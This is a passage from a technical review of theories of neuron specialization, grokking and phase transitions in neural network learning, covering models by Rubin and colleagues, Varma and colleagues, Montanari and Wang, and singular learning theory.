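- In the unspecialized phase, all neurons fluctuate around zero overlap with the teacher. Their spread along the useful direction may grow, but it stays Gaussian.
- In the mixed phase, some neurons fluctuate around zero and others around one of the outer minima.
- In the fully specialized phase, the outer minima are lower than the central one, and practically all neurons are in them.

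### How many neurons specialize

Let $\Delta S$ be the height of the specialized minimum above the unspecialized one in the action of a single neuron. If the two minima are equally wide, the share of specialized neurons is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta S}}.$$

This gives about 5% for $\Delta S = 3$, 50% for $\Delta S = 0$ and 95% for $\Delta S = -3$. Unequal widths, or several outer minima, shift the midpoint a little. The action is a large number (the input dimension, or the modulus in modular addition) times a scaled action that doesn't grow with the system. For a modulus of 401, going from 5% to 95% changes the scaled difference between the minima by only $6/401 \approx 0.015$, so on a plot of the scaled action the minima look level throughout the mixed phase, even though most neurons learn the rule during it.

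The share of specialized neurons can also stay small. In the cubic-teacher model, the condition for level minima derived earlier must hold throughout the mixed phase. It ties $u$ to the linear and cubic parts of the discrepancy, $b$ and $c$. Combining this condition with the kernel equations and treating the minima as sharp gives a share of about 1.5% in the reference network at a noise variance of 0.15. At 0.10, the share is about 2.5%, or 18 of the 700 neurons, with $b \approx 0.13$ and $c \approx -0.245$. A few specialized neurons are enough to keep the minima level because an aligned neuron responds much more strongly to the target than an unspecialized one. These figures are rough because the minima aren't really sharp at $d = 150$.

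Lowering the noise further to 0.05 leaves the share of specialized neurons at about 2.3%, because their overlap increases but their number does not. So nothing in the equations suggests that this network ever becomes fully specialized. Rubin and colleagues say both their models have the same phases, but they calculate the fully specialized phase only for modular addition.

The later scaling theory of Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel also predicts that only a small minority of neurons specialize. Under standard scaling, about $\sqrt{N/d}$ neurons specialize in a network of width $N$, so their share falls as $1/\sqrt{Nd}$. In a three-layer network, specialization can shift from the first layer to the second as the first layer gets wider. The number of specialized neurons in the first layer initially grows roughly as the cube root of its width. Neurons in the second layer then align with the teacher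 instead, and the first layer goes back toward its unspecialized distribution. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel observed this shift in trained networks.

### Modular addition, one frequency at a time

Rubin and colleagues' second model is Gromov's network for modular addition, whose neurons square their input. The theory assumes training on the entire addition table, so there are no unseen cells, and they solve it numerically without training any networks. The model is useful because symmetry reduces the whole discrepancy to one number.

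Adding $q$ to the first number and $q'$ to the second adds $q + q'$ to the answer. Multiplying both numbers by the same nonzero factor multiplies the answer by that factor. Either change only relabels the table, so the kernel, averaged over the long-run distribution, must be unaffected. The additions imply that the kernel doesn't mix different waves of the form

$$e^{2\pi i(kx + k'y)/p}.$$

Because the modulus $p$ is prime, the multiplications can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so the kernel treats all waves with $k = k' \neq 0$ alike. The correct answer depends only on $x + y$, so the target consists of exactly these waves. The network must therefore learn them all to the same extent, and its discrepancy is the target multiplied by a number $\delta$, which is 1 if the network has learned nothing and 0 if it has learned everything.

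Before the transition, the kernel stays the same even when $x$ and $y$ are multiplied by different factors, a symmetry that the addition table lacks. The kernel therefore gives equal weight to all $(p-1)^2$ waves with two nonzero frequencies. For $p = 401$ there are 160,000 of these waves, and the target contains only 400 of them. A network with this kernel needs a number of examples comparable to the size of the whole table.

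Specialization breaks the extra symmetry. Let $|w_k|$ and $|v_k|$ be the amplitudes of the wave with frequency $k$ in a neuron's weights for the first and the second number. The action is a sum of separate terms, one for each frequency:

$$S_k = p\left[\frac{|w_k|^2 + |v_k|^2}{2} - u\,\delta^2|w_k|^2|v_k|^2 + \frac{g}{6}\left(|w_k|^6 + |v_k|^6\right)\right], \qquad u = \frac{2\sigma_a^2p^2}{N\sigma^4}.$$

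The first term is weight decay, and the second lowers the action when a neuron responds to the sum. Rubin and colleagues added the third, a penalty of strength $g$. Because the neurons square their input, the second term grows faster with the weights than weight decay does, and without the penalty the action would have no minimum. They chose a form of the penalty that keeps the frequencies separate. They report similar results for a more natural penalty on the sixth power of each weight, though only with a further approximation.

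At every minimum the two amplitudes are equal. Writing $\Phi$ for their common square gives

$$\frac{S_k}{p} = \Phi - u\,\delta^2\Phi^2 + \frac{g}{3}\Phi^3 .$$

This is the textbook free energy for a first-order transition, with $\Phi$ in place of $m^2$. The coefficient of $\Phi$ is always 1, so the minimum at zero never disappears. A second minimum is level with it when both the expression and its slope vanish at some positive $\Phi$, which requires

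$$\Phi = \sqrt{\frac{3}{g}}, \qquad u\,\delta^2 = \sqrt{\frac{4g}{3}} .$$

The second equation fixes the error throughout the mixed phase. Since $u$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^4$, $\delta$ must be proportional to $\sigma^2$. Rubin and colleagues use $N = 1000$, $p = 401$, $\sigma_a^2 = 0.002/N$ and $g = 0.0001$, so that $u \approx 0.000643/\sigma^4$ and

$$\delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{0.236}.$$

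Above a noise variance of 0.236, neurons could specialize only if the error were larger than 1, so none do. Below that value, the error falls linearly as the noise variance decreases, reaching 0.74 at a noise variance of 0.175.

The numerical solution agrees well with this estimate. Rubin and colleagues find a mixed phase between noise variances of about 0.227 and 0.175, over which the error falls from 1 to about 0.7. Their phase starts at a slightly lower variance than estimated because the modulus is finite and they count from where the specialized minima already have a noticeable probability.

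### A missing factor and too many frequencies

The line for $\delta$ does not determine how many neurons specialize. That depends on how strongly the kernel responds to the target, which is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The regression formula is $\delta = \sigma^2/(\lambda + \sigma^2)$. In the appendix where Rubin and colleagues solve the model, $\lambda$ is $\sigma_a^2\Phi^2$ times the share of neurons that carry a given frequency, or 0.06 times that share. The share is then $(0.236 - \sigma^2)/0.06$:

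| Noise variance | Remaining error $\delta$ | Share of neurons carrying a given frequency | Average number of frequencies per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.240 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.227 | 0.96 | 15% | 30 |
| 0.200 | 0.85 | 60% | 120 |
| 0.176 | 0.75 | 100% | 200 |

This reproduces the published end of the mixed phase, but the formula for $\lambda$ lacks a factor of $4p^2$, about 640,000, which appears in the derivation of the action one appendix earlier. The factor is needed because without it the formula does not give the kernel that Rubin and colleagues state for a network before the transition. With it, the minima would stay level even if less than one neuron in 100,000 had learned the rule. That is far less than one neuron per frequency in a network of 1,000, so it no longer makes sense to average over neurons. The condition for level minima doesn't involve $\lambda$, so the start of the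 mixed phase and the straight line still hold for a sufficiently wide network, but the end at 0.175 and the existence of a fully specialized phase at these settings do not.

The last column of the table also limits the comparison with trained networks. At an outer minimum, a neuron's weights for the first number contain the wave $2|w_k|\cos(2\pi kx/p + \varphi)$, and its weights for the second number contain a similar wave. These are the cosine weights that Gromov wrote down and found after training, and the input phases are free here, as they are in Gromov's solution. Gromov's condition on the phase of the output weights doesn't appear in the action, because Rubin and colleagues averaged over those weights.

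Each of Gromov's neurons has a single frequency, but in the action above the frequencies don't interact, so a neuron can carry many at once. In the published fully specialized phase, it would carry all 200. The theory explains why cosines appear and why their phases are free, but not why each neuron has only one frequency.

### The average error bends instead of jumping

Without the feedback, the transition in the modular model would be far more abrupt. If $\delta$ stayed at 1, lowering the noise variance by about 0.000005 near 0.236 would raise the share of neurons carrying a given frequency from 5% to 95%. With the feedback and the published formula for $\lambda$, the same increase requires a drop of 0.054, about 10,000 times as much.

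A neuron's two states are far apart, with $\Phi$ close to zero in one and about 173 in the other, but the network's average error changes continuously as the noise varies. The error has a kink at 0.236, where its slope goes from zero to about 4.2. Rubin and colleagues connect the sudden start of this decline with grokking. But the start is sudden only as a function of noise, and just past the kink the error has hardly fallen.

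The label "first-order" fits the action of a single neuron, whose separate minima cross, but by the usual classification the network as a whole has a second-order transition when the noise changes. With the prior held fixed, the average training loss is the derivative of the network's free energy with respect to $1/\sigma^2$, so a kink in the loss is a jump in the free energy's second derivative. The same happens in the vapor as its volume changes at constant temperature, because the pressure is continuous and has a kink where droplets start to form. An experimenter who measures only the network's average output should look for a kink. The coexisting states show up in the distribution of weights over neurons, where Rubin and colleagues found them in their 200 networks.

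### What the competing states are

The two minima are states of single neurons, rather than a memorizing network and a generalizing network, and in the mixed phase one network contains neurons in both states. An unspecialized neuron hasn't memorized anything. Its weights are close to what weight decay and noise would produce without data, and in the cubic-teacher model such neurons together learn much of the linear part of the target. Memorizing requires a limited training set, but the theory averages over all inputs instead. In the separate runs with 600 examples, networks did generalize late, but the extra minima belonged to single neurons there too. In 2025 Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel still described the link between specialization and grokking as only potential.

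No one has demonstrated hysteresis in these networks either. A test would have to lower and then raise the noise in the same network, and the two models should behave very differently. In the cubic-teacher network at $d = 150$, the hill between the minima is only 1.6 high at the crossing, so neurons can move back and forth easily and their state would depend little on their history. In the modular model the hill is about 26 times the modulus, or roughly 10,000 for $p = 401$, and Langevin noise would practically never carry a neuron over it. The calculation gives the most probable state of the modular network, but a network that starts with small weights might never reach it.

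### When specialization jumps and when it grows

Other theories disagree about whether specialization is abrupt, and much of the disagreement comes from the activation function. Nguyen and Barbier study the question in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026). Their teacher is itself a network, with a number of hidden neurons proportional to the input dimension. Each teacher neuron has a weight vector, or feature, for the student to recover, and an output weight $v_i$ that determines how much the feature matters. The overlap with feature $i$ is the value of $q$ between 0 and 1 that maximizes

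$$\Lambda_i\,G(q) + q + \ln(1-q), \qquad \Lambda_i = \frac{n v_i^2/d}{\Delta + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\Lambda_i$ is a signal-to-noise ratio, $\Delta$ is the variance of the label noise, and $\varepsilon$ is the student's remaining error. The function $G$ measures how similar the outputs of two neurons are when their weights overlap by $q$.

For small $q$, the last two terms are approximately $-q^2/2$. If the activation function is the cubic polynomial $H_3$, scaled to unit variance, then $G(q) = q^3$, so $\Lambda_i G(q)$ is smaller than $q^2/2$ near zero however large $\Lambda_i$ is. A sufficiently small overlap is therefore worse than none, and the best overlap has to jump. Setting the two maxima equal gives a jump from 0 to about 0.65 at $\Lambda_i \approx 1.46$. If $G$ instead begins with a $q^2$ term, zero overlap becomes unstable once there is enough data, and the overlap grows continuously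 from zero. Nguyen and Barbier find such a transition for a single neuron whose activation is the absolute value. They exclude activations with a quadratic part from their main theory and attribute the jumps to this restriction.

Erf is odd, so it has no quadratic part, and ReLU does have one. That fits a contrast that Afanah and Rosenow draw in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*. A soft committee machine is a two-layer network that adds up its hidden neurons with fixed, equal output weights. With S-shaped activations its specialization is first-order and has pronounced metastable states. With ReLU, Afanah and Rosenow find that the free energy near the transition has the form

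$$F = \text{const} + c_2\Delta_s^2 + c_4\Delta_s^4,$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the difference between a student neuron's overlap with its own teacher neuron and its overlap with the others. The coefficient $c_4$ is positive and $c_2$ changes sign at a critical amount of data, so $\Delta_s$ grows as the square root of the distance from the transition. Their calculation assumes that all hidden neurons specialize equally, so it could not have found a mixed phase.

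Whether the transition is first-order also depends on the number of neurons. The 1999 paper *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* reports a first-order transition for three or more hidden neurons and a continuous one for two. A $\Delta_s^3$ term in the free energy normally produces a jump. The free energy can contain this term with three or more neurons, but not with two, because changing the sign of $\Delta_s$ then only swaps the neurons' roles. In one of the first-order cases, the specialized state becomes the most probable when the scaled amount of data reaches about 88, but the unspecialized state remains locally stable beyond that. *The committee machine* (2018) also finds a continuous transition for two hidden neurons with Gaussian weights. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) finds one for two attention heads, whose overlaps with the features they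 could learn separate gradually as the amount of data grows.

In the theory of Nguyen and Barbier, a network can be partly specialized for a different reason than in the model of Rubin and colleagues. The features with the largest output weights cross the threshold first, and each one makes the error drop in a small step. Learning one feature reduces $\varepsilon$, which raises $\Lambda_i$ for all the others and makes them easier to learn. In the mixed phase, by contrast, the neurons learn the same feature, and each one that learns it weakens the pull on the rest. In Nguyen and Barbier's theory, some features remain unlearned because their signals are weaker, and no two minima have to stay equally deep over a range of noise or data. *Statistical physics of deep learning* reports similar unevenness between layers, with specialization spreading from the shallow layers to the deeper ones.

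These jumps are also properties of the most probable state. Nguyen and Barbier checked the predicted overlaps by Monte Carlo sampling, but they started the learnable features at the teacher's weights. The agreement supports the predicted sizes of the overlaps but doesn't show that a student starting from random weights would find them at the predicted amount of data. When they trained students with Adam, the weakest 5% or so of the features remained unlearned even with enough data to recover all of them. They could not tell whether a barrier or the details of the training procedure caused this.

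## A threshold in the amount of data and a delay in training time

The theories so far predict how the most probable state of a network changes with the noise, the width or the amount of data. Grokking happens within a single training run, while the experimenter holds all of these constant. Researchers call both a transition, but either can occur without the other. (Singular learning theory calls them Bayesian and dynamical transitions, and compares them in a toy network that stores more features than it has neurons.)

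A threshold in the amount of data is a jump in final test accuracy between training runs that use slightly different amounts of data. A delay in training time occurs within a single run, when test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training examples.

On a map of test accuracy with the amount of data on the horizontal axis and training time on the vertical axis, a boundary separates low from high accuracy. If the boundary stays flat near the bottom and turns straight up at a critical amount of data, the task has a threshold but no run generalizes late. Every run generalizes late, with no threshold, if the boundary stays near the top across the whole map. Experiments usually find a boundary that climbs steeply as the amount of data falls. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) gives typical numbers for modular addition. The network fitted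 its training examples within about 500 steps, almost regardless of how many there were. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, its test accuracy stayed below 50%. At the critical size it needed about 3,500 steps to generalize, and with more data this fell to about 500, so the delay disappeared.

Every experiment ends after a finite number of training steps. If accuracy is compared across amounts of data at that point, a threshold appears even when less data only delays learning and never prevents it. A real threshold would stop moving as training gets longer. In the permutation experiments of Power and colleagues, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened training by 40 to 50%. If that rate continued, training for ten times as many steps would lower the apparent threshold by about six percentage points.

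The threshold also depends on the network's width. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that transformers with a larger hidden size need less data to reach near-perfect accuracy on modular addition. But in the two-layer theory of Rubin and colleagues, a wider network needs more data before its neurons specialize, so the two thresholds don't seem to measure the same thing.

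### Enough equations to determine the representation

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) derive a data threshold without using a free energy. Their network learns ordinary addition of two whole numbers between 0 and $p-1$. It represents each number $i$ by a trainable vector $E_i$, called an embedding. It then adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder network, which produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If $E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both, so once it gets 6 + 8 right, it also gets 5 + 9 right.

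Training can enforce such equalities. If $i+j$ and $m+n$ are both in the training set and have the same answer, a decoder that never maps two different inputs to the same output can fit them only if

$$E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n .$$

These equations still hold after shifting or stretching all the embeddings. If the training set contains enough equations to rule out every other change, the embeddings lie evenly spaced on a line, $E_k = a + kb$, and the network can add any two numbers.

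Counting equations gives a rough estimate of the threshold. For $p = 10$ there are 55 different sums, and the embeddings need eight independent equations. A training set of $n$ sums with $c$ different answers supplies at most $n - c$. A random 40% of the table contains 22 sums with 13.7 different answers on average, which gives at most about 8.3 equations. The corresponding figure is 4.7 equations for 16 sums and 12.6 for 28. Liu and colleagues find a critical training fraction of about 0.4 for $p = 10$, both when they calculate how often a random training set determines the line and when they train networks. Larger tables should have lower critical fractions, because the number of equations needed grows in proportion to $p$ and the size of the table in proportion to $p^2$.

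To estimate the training time, Liu and colleagues model the embeddings as following gradient descent on the average squared violation of the equations. This loss is quadratic, so the embeddings split into independent components, each of which decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$ with its own rate $\lambda$. The two smallest rates are always zero because shifting or stretching a line of evenly spaced embeddings leaves the equations satisfied. The third smallest, $\lambda_3$, is the rate of the slowest component that has to disappear, so the time to generalize is proportional to $1/\lambda_3$. Below the critical fraction of data, $\lambda_3$ is usually zero and the embeddings never reach the line. Above it, $\lambda_3$ rises on average with the amount of data. Real networks also generalized faster with more data, but the predicted number of steps matched only qualitatively.

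In this theory, training slows down near the threshold even though there are no competing states. The loss is quadratic, so it has no barriers that could trap the network. With too little data, many arrangements of the embeddings have equally low loss, so training won't necessarily arrange them in a line. The theory also leaves out the decoder, so it doesn't describe how quickly the network fits its training examples, which we would need to know to predict a delay.

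Liu and colleagues trained a network on 45 of the 55 sums and varied only the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Depending on these settings, the network generalized promptly, generalized late, only memorized, or failed to fit the training set. With strong dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, a transformer learning addition modulo 53 generalized in under 1,000 steps, without the delay.

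They call these four outcomes phases but define them using a budget of 100,000 training steps. A run counts as grokking if training and test accuracy both pass 90% within the budget, at least 1,000 steps apart. A run that would generalize at step 200,000 counts as memorization. Their phase diagrams are therefore horizontal cuts through the map, and the boundaries needn't be transitions between final states.

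### When generalizing costs less than memorizing

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats memorization as a rival solution that needs larger weights as the training set grows. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by scaling up its logits, the scores it assigns to the possible answers. This normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network that computes an answer, is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm.

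As the training set grows, a memorizing circuit needs a larger norm to produce the same logits, while the norm of a generalizing circuit can stay the same. Varma and colleagues define the critical dataset size as the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

They measured the two norms in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. For the memorizing circuit, they trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. For the generalizing circuit, they used large training sets and kept only networks whose logits consisted almost entirely of cosine waves. As predicted, the norm needed to produce given logits rose with the amount of data for the memorizing circuit and stayed flat for the generalizing one. Both norms varied considerably between random initializations.

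The argument resembles one about two free energies crossing, but it depends only on losses and norms, not on the number of weight settings that implement each solution. It therefore corresponds to Langevin training in the limit of vanishing noise, where the state with the lowest total loss dominates.

Whether the crossing makes the final state jump is a separate matter, and a simple model from the same paper helps to answer it. Two fixed circuits, one generalizing and one memorizing, contribute to the output with strengths $w_g$ and $w_m$, and both give the same output on the training examples. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by a factor multiplies its output by that factor to the power $h$. At strength $w$ the circuit then has norm $w^{1/h}P$, where $P$ is its norm at strength 1. The training loss depends only on the sum of the strengths, so weight decay determines how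 they split, by minimizing

$$w_g^{2/h}P_g^2 + w_m^{2/h}P_m^2 .$$

Take two equally efficient circuits with $P_g = P_m = 1$ and strengths $s$ and $1-s$. For $h = 1$ the penalty is $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, which is lowest at an even split. For $h = 4$ it is $\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{1-s}$, which is lowest when one circuit does everything and highest at an even split. Whenever $h$ is greater than 2, there are two minima with a hill between them, and the lower one changes when the efficiencies cross, as in a first-order transition. When $h$ is less than 2 there is a single minimum, with

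$$\frac{w_g}{w_m} = \left(\frac{P_m}{P_g}\right)^{2h/(2-h)},$$

and the network moves smoothly from one circuit to the other.

In a plain ReLU network without constant terms, $h$ equals the number of layers. A signal in the transformers passes through more than two layers of weights, so this argument suggests a jump. But when Varma and colleagues started from a generalizing network and trained it on subsets of different sizes, the ratio of generalizing to memorizing logits rose smoothly with the amount of data, over six orders of magnitude. Real circuits may share weights, which the model doesn't allow, and the measured logits are an imperfect proxy for a circuit's strength.

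The same model also produces a delay without a jump in the final state. In their simulation, Varma and colleagues set $h = 1.2$ and gave the generalizing circuit half the norm of the memorizing one. The formula then gives a mixture of 8 to 1, which would change smoothly if the efficiencies changed. Each circuit's strength was the product of two trainable numbers, and the generalizing circuit grew slowly because it started from a small value. It became noticeable only around step 2,500, and the test loss fell late. When both circuits started from the same values, the minimum was unchanged, but the test loss fell together with the training loss.

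### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the training set determines which circuit a network uses, removing data should undo generalization. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the full table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on only a subset. They added no new examples, so any loss of accuracy could not come from new examples displacing old ones. Networks with a large enough subset kept their accuracy. Those with a small one fell almost to zero on the missing cells while still fitting the training cells perfectly, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. The subset size below which this happened barely changed with the strength of weight decay. Their theory predicts this because weight decay multiplies both circuits' penalties by the same factor.

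Near the threshold, a network might also end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy long after fitting the training set, an outcome they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. They suspect that such a network learns several generalizing circuits in turn, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last. The intermediate levels may therefore be temporary.

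Comparing the two experiments gives the most direct sign of metastability. Networks that started from the generalizing solution still had about 70% test accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 for the same accuracy. The outcome depends on the starting point as well as the data, much as in hysteresis, and Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. In the ungrokking experiments, runs that started from the generalizing solution also ended with lower training loss than runs that started from random weights, so the randomly started networks had not reached the best available minimum.

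These networks may have been stuck, or they may have needed more time, as the network with 1,532 examples did. To find out which, an experimenter could start with a network that has memorized a small training set, add data step by step, remove it again, and then repeat the cycle more slowly. If the results at the same amount of data differ between adding and removing, however slow the cycle, the network is stuck on any practical timescale. If the difference disappears in slower cycles, that suggests the network only needed more time.

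### An onset in the long-run distribution

Göring and colleagues find a critical dataset size in the long-run distribution of the networks described earlier, which learn the product of four out of 35 ±1 inputs. Their order parameter $m$ is the overlap between the network's average output and the target, and it equals 1 for a perfect network. In both the trained networks and the theory, $m$ stayed near zero up to a dataset size between 100 and 1,000 and then rose steeply. A network with a fixed kernel improved only gradually.

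Göring and colleagues kept the ratio $\kappa^2 = \sigma^2/n$ of noise variance to number of examples constant while adding data. In Rubin and colleagues' theory only this ratio matters, so adding data this way would change nothing. Göring and colleagues put the actual training set into their equations, so their theory includes the effects of a limited sample. With few examples, many of the 52,359 other products of four inputs match some of the training answers by chance, which weakens the pull toward the correct product.

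Göring and colleagues' basic theory estimates the onset fairly well, but beyond it the error of real networks falls much faster than predicted. This mean-field theory draws every neuron from the same distribution, so it does not capture how strongly a few neurons come to dominate. They fixed this by giving each input its own adjustable prior variance, which lets weights on the four relevant inputs grow with little penalty. The revised theory closely matched the measured error over a range of dataset sizes and noise levels. It also reproduced a region in which moderate noise reduces the amount of data needed.

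They describe the onset as abrupt, but their equations suggest a continuous transition, at least when the noise is the control parameter. For unlimited data, they prove that $m = 0$ is the only solution at a critical value $\kappa_c$, and that exactly one nonzero solution exists below it. This solution shrinks to zero as $\kappa$ approaches $\kappa_c$, so $m$ grows without a jump and no second state competes with it. When there are many neurons and the prior strongly favors small weights, the equation reduces to roughly

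$$1 - m \approx \frac{\kappa^2}{\kappa_c^2} .$$

The remaining error thus has a kink at the critical noise and then falls in proportion to the noise variance, as in the modular-addition model of Rubin and colleagues. The proof assumes that the neurons' weights concentrate on a single best direction and doesn't cover the onset in dataset size. Göring and colleagues also leave open how their long-run theory connects to the course of training.

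### Why training slows down near a threshold

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, analyze gradient descent on two-layer networks trained to learn a target that depends on only a few directions in the input space. They let the input dimension $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio $n/d$. In their simplest example, the target is the square of the input's component along one direction $\theta_*$, and the network is a single neuron with a smooth variant of ReLU as its activation.

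Since $\theta_*$ and $-\theta_*$ give the same answers, training does not systematically push a neuron with no overlap with $\theta_*$ toward either one. The training examples still affect its weights, so it begins to overfit. Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of training steps produces an appreciable overlap when $d$ is large. The neuron approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, and its path from there depends on how the loss curves around that point.

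The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. During training, a small displacement along a direction of negative curvature grows. Montanari and Wang show that above a critical ratio $n/d$, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is correlated with $\theta_*$, while below that ratio no eigenvector has a noticeable component along $\theta_*$. For the single neuron, the critical ratio is about 6.0. This value agrees well with training runs in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, where they counted a run as successful if the correlation between the neuron's weights and $\theta_*$ exceeded one half.

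As the ratio falls toward 6.0, the gap between the isolated eigenvalue and the others shrinks, so the neuron takes longer to turn toward $\theta_*$. Just above the threshold, the delay may be too long to observe. Far above it, the neuron can't overfit much and the gap between training and test error stays small. At a ratio of 17.5, in 5,000 dimensions, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the neuron aligned with $\theta_*$, and both losses settled at about 0.6. The neuron never fitted its training data perfectly, so this is grokking only in the looser sense that a gap between the two losses opens and later closes.

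The theorem on the Hessian covers only a fixed number of training steps as $d$ grows. The neuron takes longer to turn toward $\theta_*$, on a timescale proportional to the logarithm of $d$. Montanari and Wang support the link between the eigenvalue and this later learning with a heuristic argument and simulations, but leave its proof as an open problem.

### What it takes to get a delay from a threshold

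We need a further assumption about how training explores the possible states to derive a delay from an equilibrium calculation. The network has to enter the state that is less probable at equilibrium, stay there much longer than it takes to fit the training data, and leave before the run ends.

The network may not stay in the losing state for long. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, equal starting values removed the delay. In a real network, the optimizer's settings can also remove it, as Liu and colleagues found with dropout.

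Training may also never leave the state in which it gets stuck. Montanari and Wang's single neuron needs about six examples per dimension when it starts from random weights, but only about a fifth as many when a separate algorithm first estimates $\theta_*$ and supplies the starting weights. Between these two amounts, the same training procedure usually succeeds from the estimated weights and fails from random ones. A theory that assigns a single final state to each amount of data cannot reproduce this. Langevin noise would eventually erase the difference, but if a barrier separates the states, crossing it may take longer than any experiment. Varma and colleagues trained their transformers on the whole training set at every step, without added noise, so the final states needn't follow the long-run distribution.

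A delay that grows near a threshold can also occur in both continuous and first-order transitions, so it doesn't distinguish them. In the earlier example of a continuous transition, $F(m) = am^2/2 + m^4$ with $a$ slightly below zero, a small $m$ grows at the rate $|a|$. Halving the distance to the transition therefore doubles the wait, even though there is no hill to cross. In a first-order transition, a finite system can leave the metastable state in finite time even at the crossing, and the wait shortens as the other state becomes more favorable.

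Varying the size of the system could also test whether the delay comes from slow growth or from crossing a hill. Bi and colleagues already vary the modulus in modular addition to test whether the change with the amount of data is a transition at all, and the delay could be compared across sizes in a similar way. If the neuron of Montanari and Wang starts with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ that grows exponentially at a rate $\lambda$, it needs a time of about $\ln(d)/(2\lambda)$ to align with the target. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 dimensions at the same ratio $n/d$ would lengthen this time by only 8%. If the network instead had to cross a hill whose height is proportional to $d$, and the wait at 5,000 dimensions were a million steps, doubling the dimension would raise it to roughly a trillion.

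## Singular learning theory and the competition between solutions

Varma and colleagues compared memorizing and generalizing circuits by their weight norms but didn't consider how many settings of the weights implement each solution. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this with one number per solution, the learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means more of the nearby weight settings do almost as well as the solution. Some researchers describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high coefficient to a generalizing solution with a low one.

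### The volume of near-optimal weights

Let $L(w)$ be the average loss per example, and let $w^*$ be a local minimum of it. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. This volume shrinks along with the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

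At some solutions the formula contains an extra power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which changes the free energy only slightly.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) illustrates this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the near-optimal weights fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, which is zero along both axes, they fill a cross-shaped region, and $\lambda = 1/4$. Reducing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 16 also reduces the disc's area by a factor of 16, but only halves the area of the cross.

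If the loss curves upward in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output, which lowers $\lambda$.

The free energy follows from the volume. After $n$ examples, weights with an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ are less probable than $w^*$ by a factor of $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so only those with an excess loss of about $1/n$ or less contribute much. Their volume is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}$. Multiplying by the likelihood $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives

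$$F \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda\log n + \text{const}.$$

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data, and the second measures how rare its near-optimal weights are. The constant includes the prior probability of $w^*$. The formula is an approximation for large $n$.

### When two free energies cross

Suppose one solution is simple but inaccurate. A second solution has a coefficient that is higher by 100 and a loss that is lower by 0.1 per example. Ignoring the constants, their free energies are equal when

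$$0.1\,n = 100\log n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{n}{\log n} = 1000,$$

which happens at $n \approx 9{,}100$. (The equation also has a root just above $n = 1$, where the formula is meaningless.)

| Examples $n$ | Cost of the higher coefficient, $100\log n$ | Gain from the lower loss, $0.1n$ | Solution with lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 691 | 100 | simple |
| 5,000 | 852 | 500 | simple |
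| 9,000 | 910 | 900 | simple |
| 9,200 | 913 | 920 | accurate |
| 20,000 | 990 | 2,000 | accurate |

At 9,000 examples the simple solution is about 36,000 times as probable as the accurate one, but at 9,200 the accurate one is about 1,500 times as probable as the simple one. This switch is a first-order transition with the amount of data, $n$, as the control parameter. As $n$ grows, the probability moves toward the solution with lower loss and higher $\lambda$.

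### Two solutions that both fit the training set

During the plateau in grokking, the network already fits its training examples, so the memorizing and generalizing solutions have nearly the same training loss. If the losses are equal, the terms in $n$ cancel, and the free energies differ by the gap in $\lambda$ times $\log n$. For a gap of 100, the difference is 460 at $n = 100$ and 921 at $n = 10{,}000$. The difference never changes sign as $n$ grows, so the solution with the lower $\lambda$ is more probable throughout.

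Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, write that competition between solutions with comparable training loss can produce a sharp switch at a critical sample size. The leading terms of the free energy don't produce such a switch, though a large enough difference in the constant terms could. If the constant favored the memorizing solution by 700, for example, the free energies would cross at $n = e^7 \approx 1{,}100$. But the constant would then be as large as the $\log n$ term, so there would be little reason to trust an expansion that treats it as a small correction.

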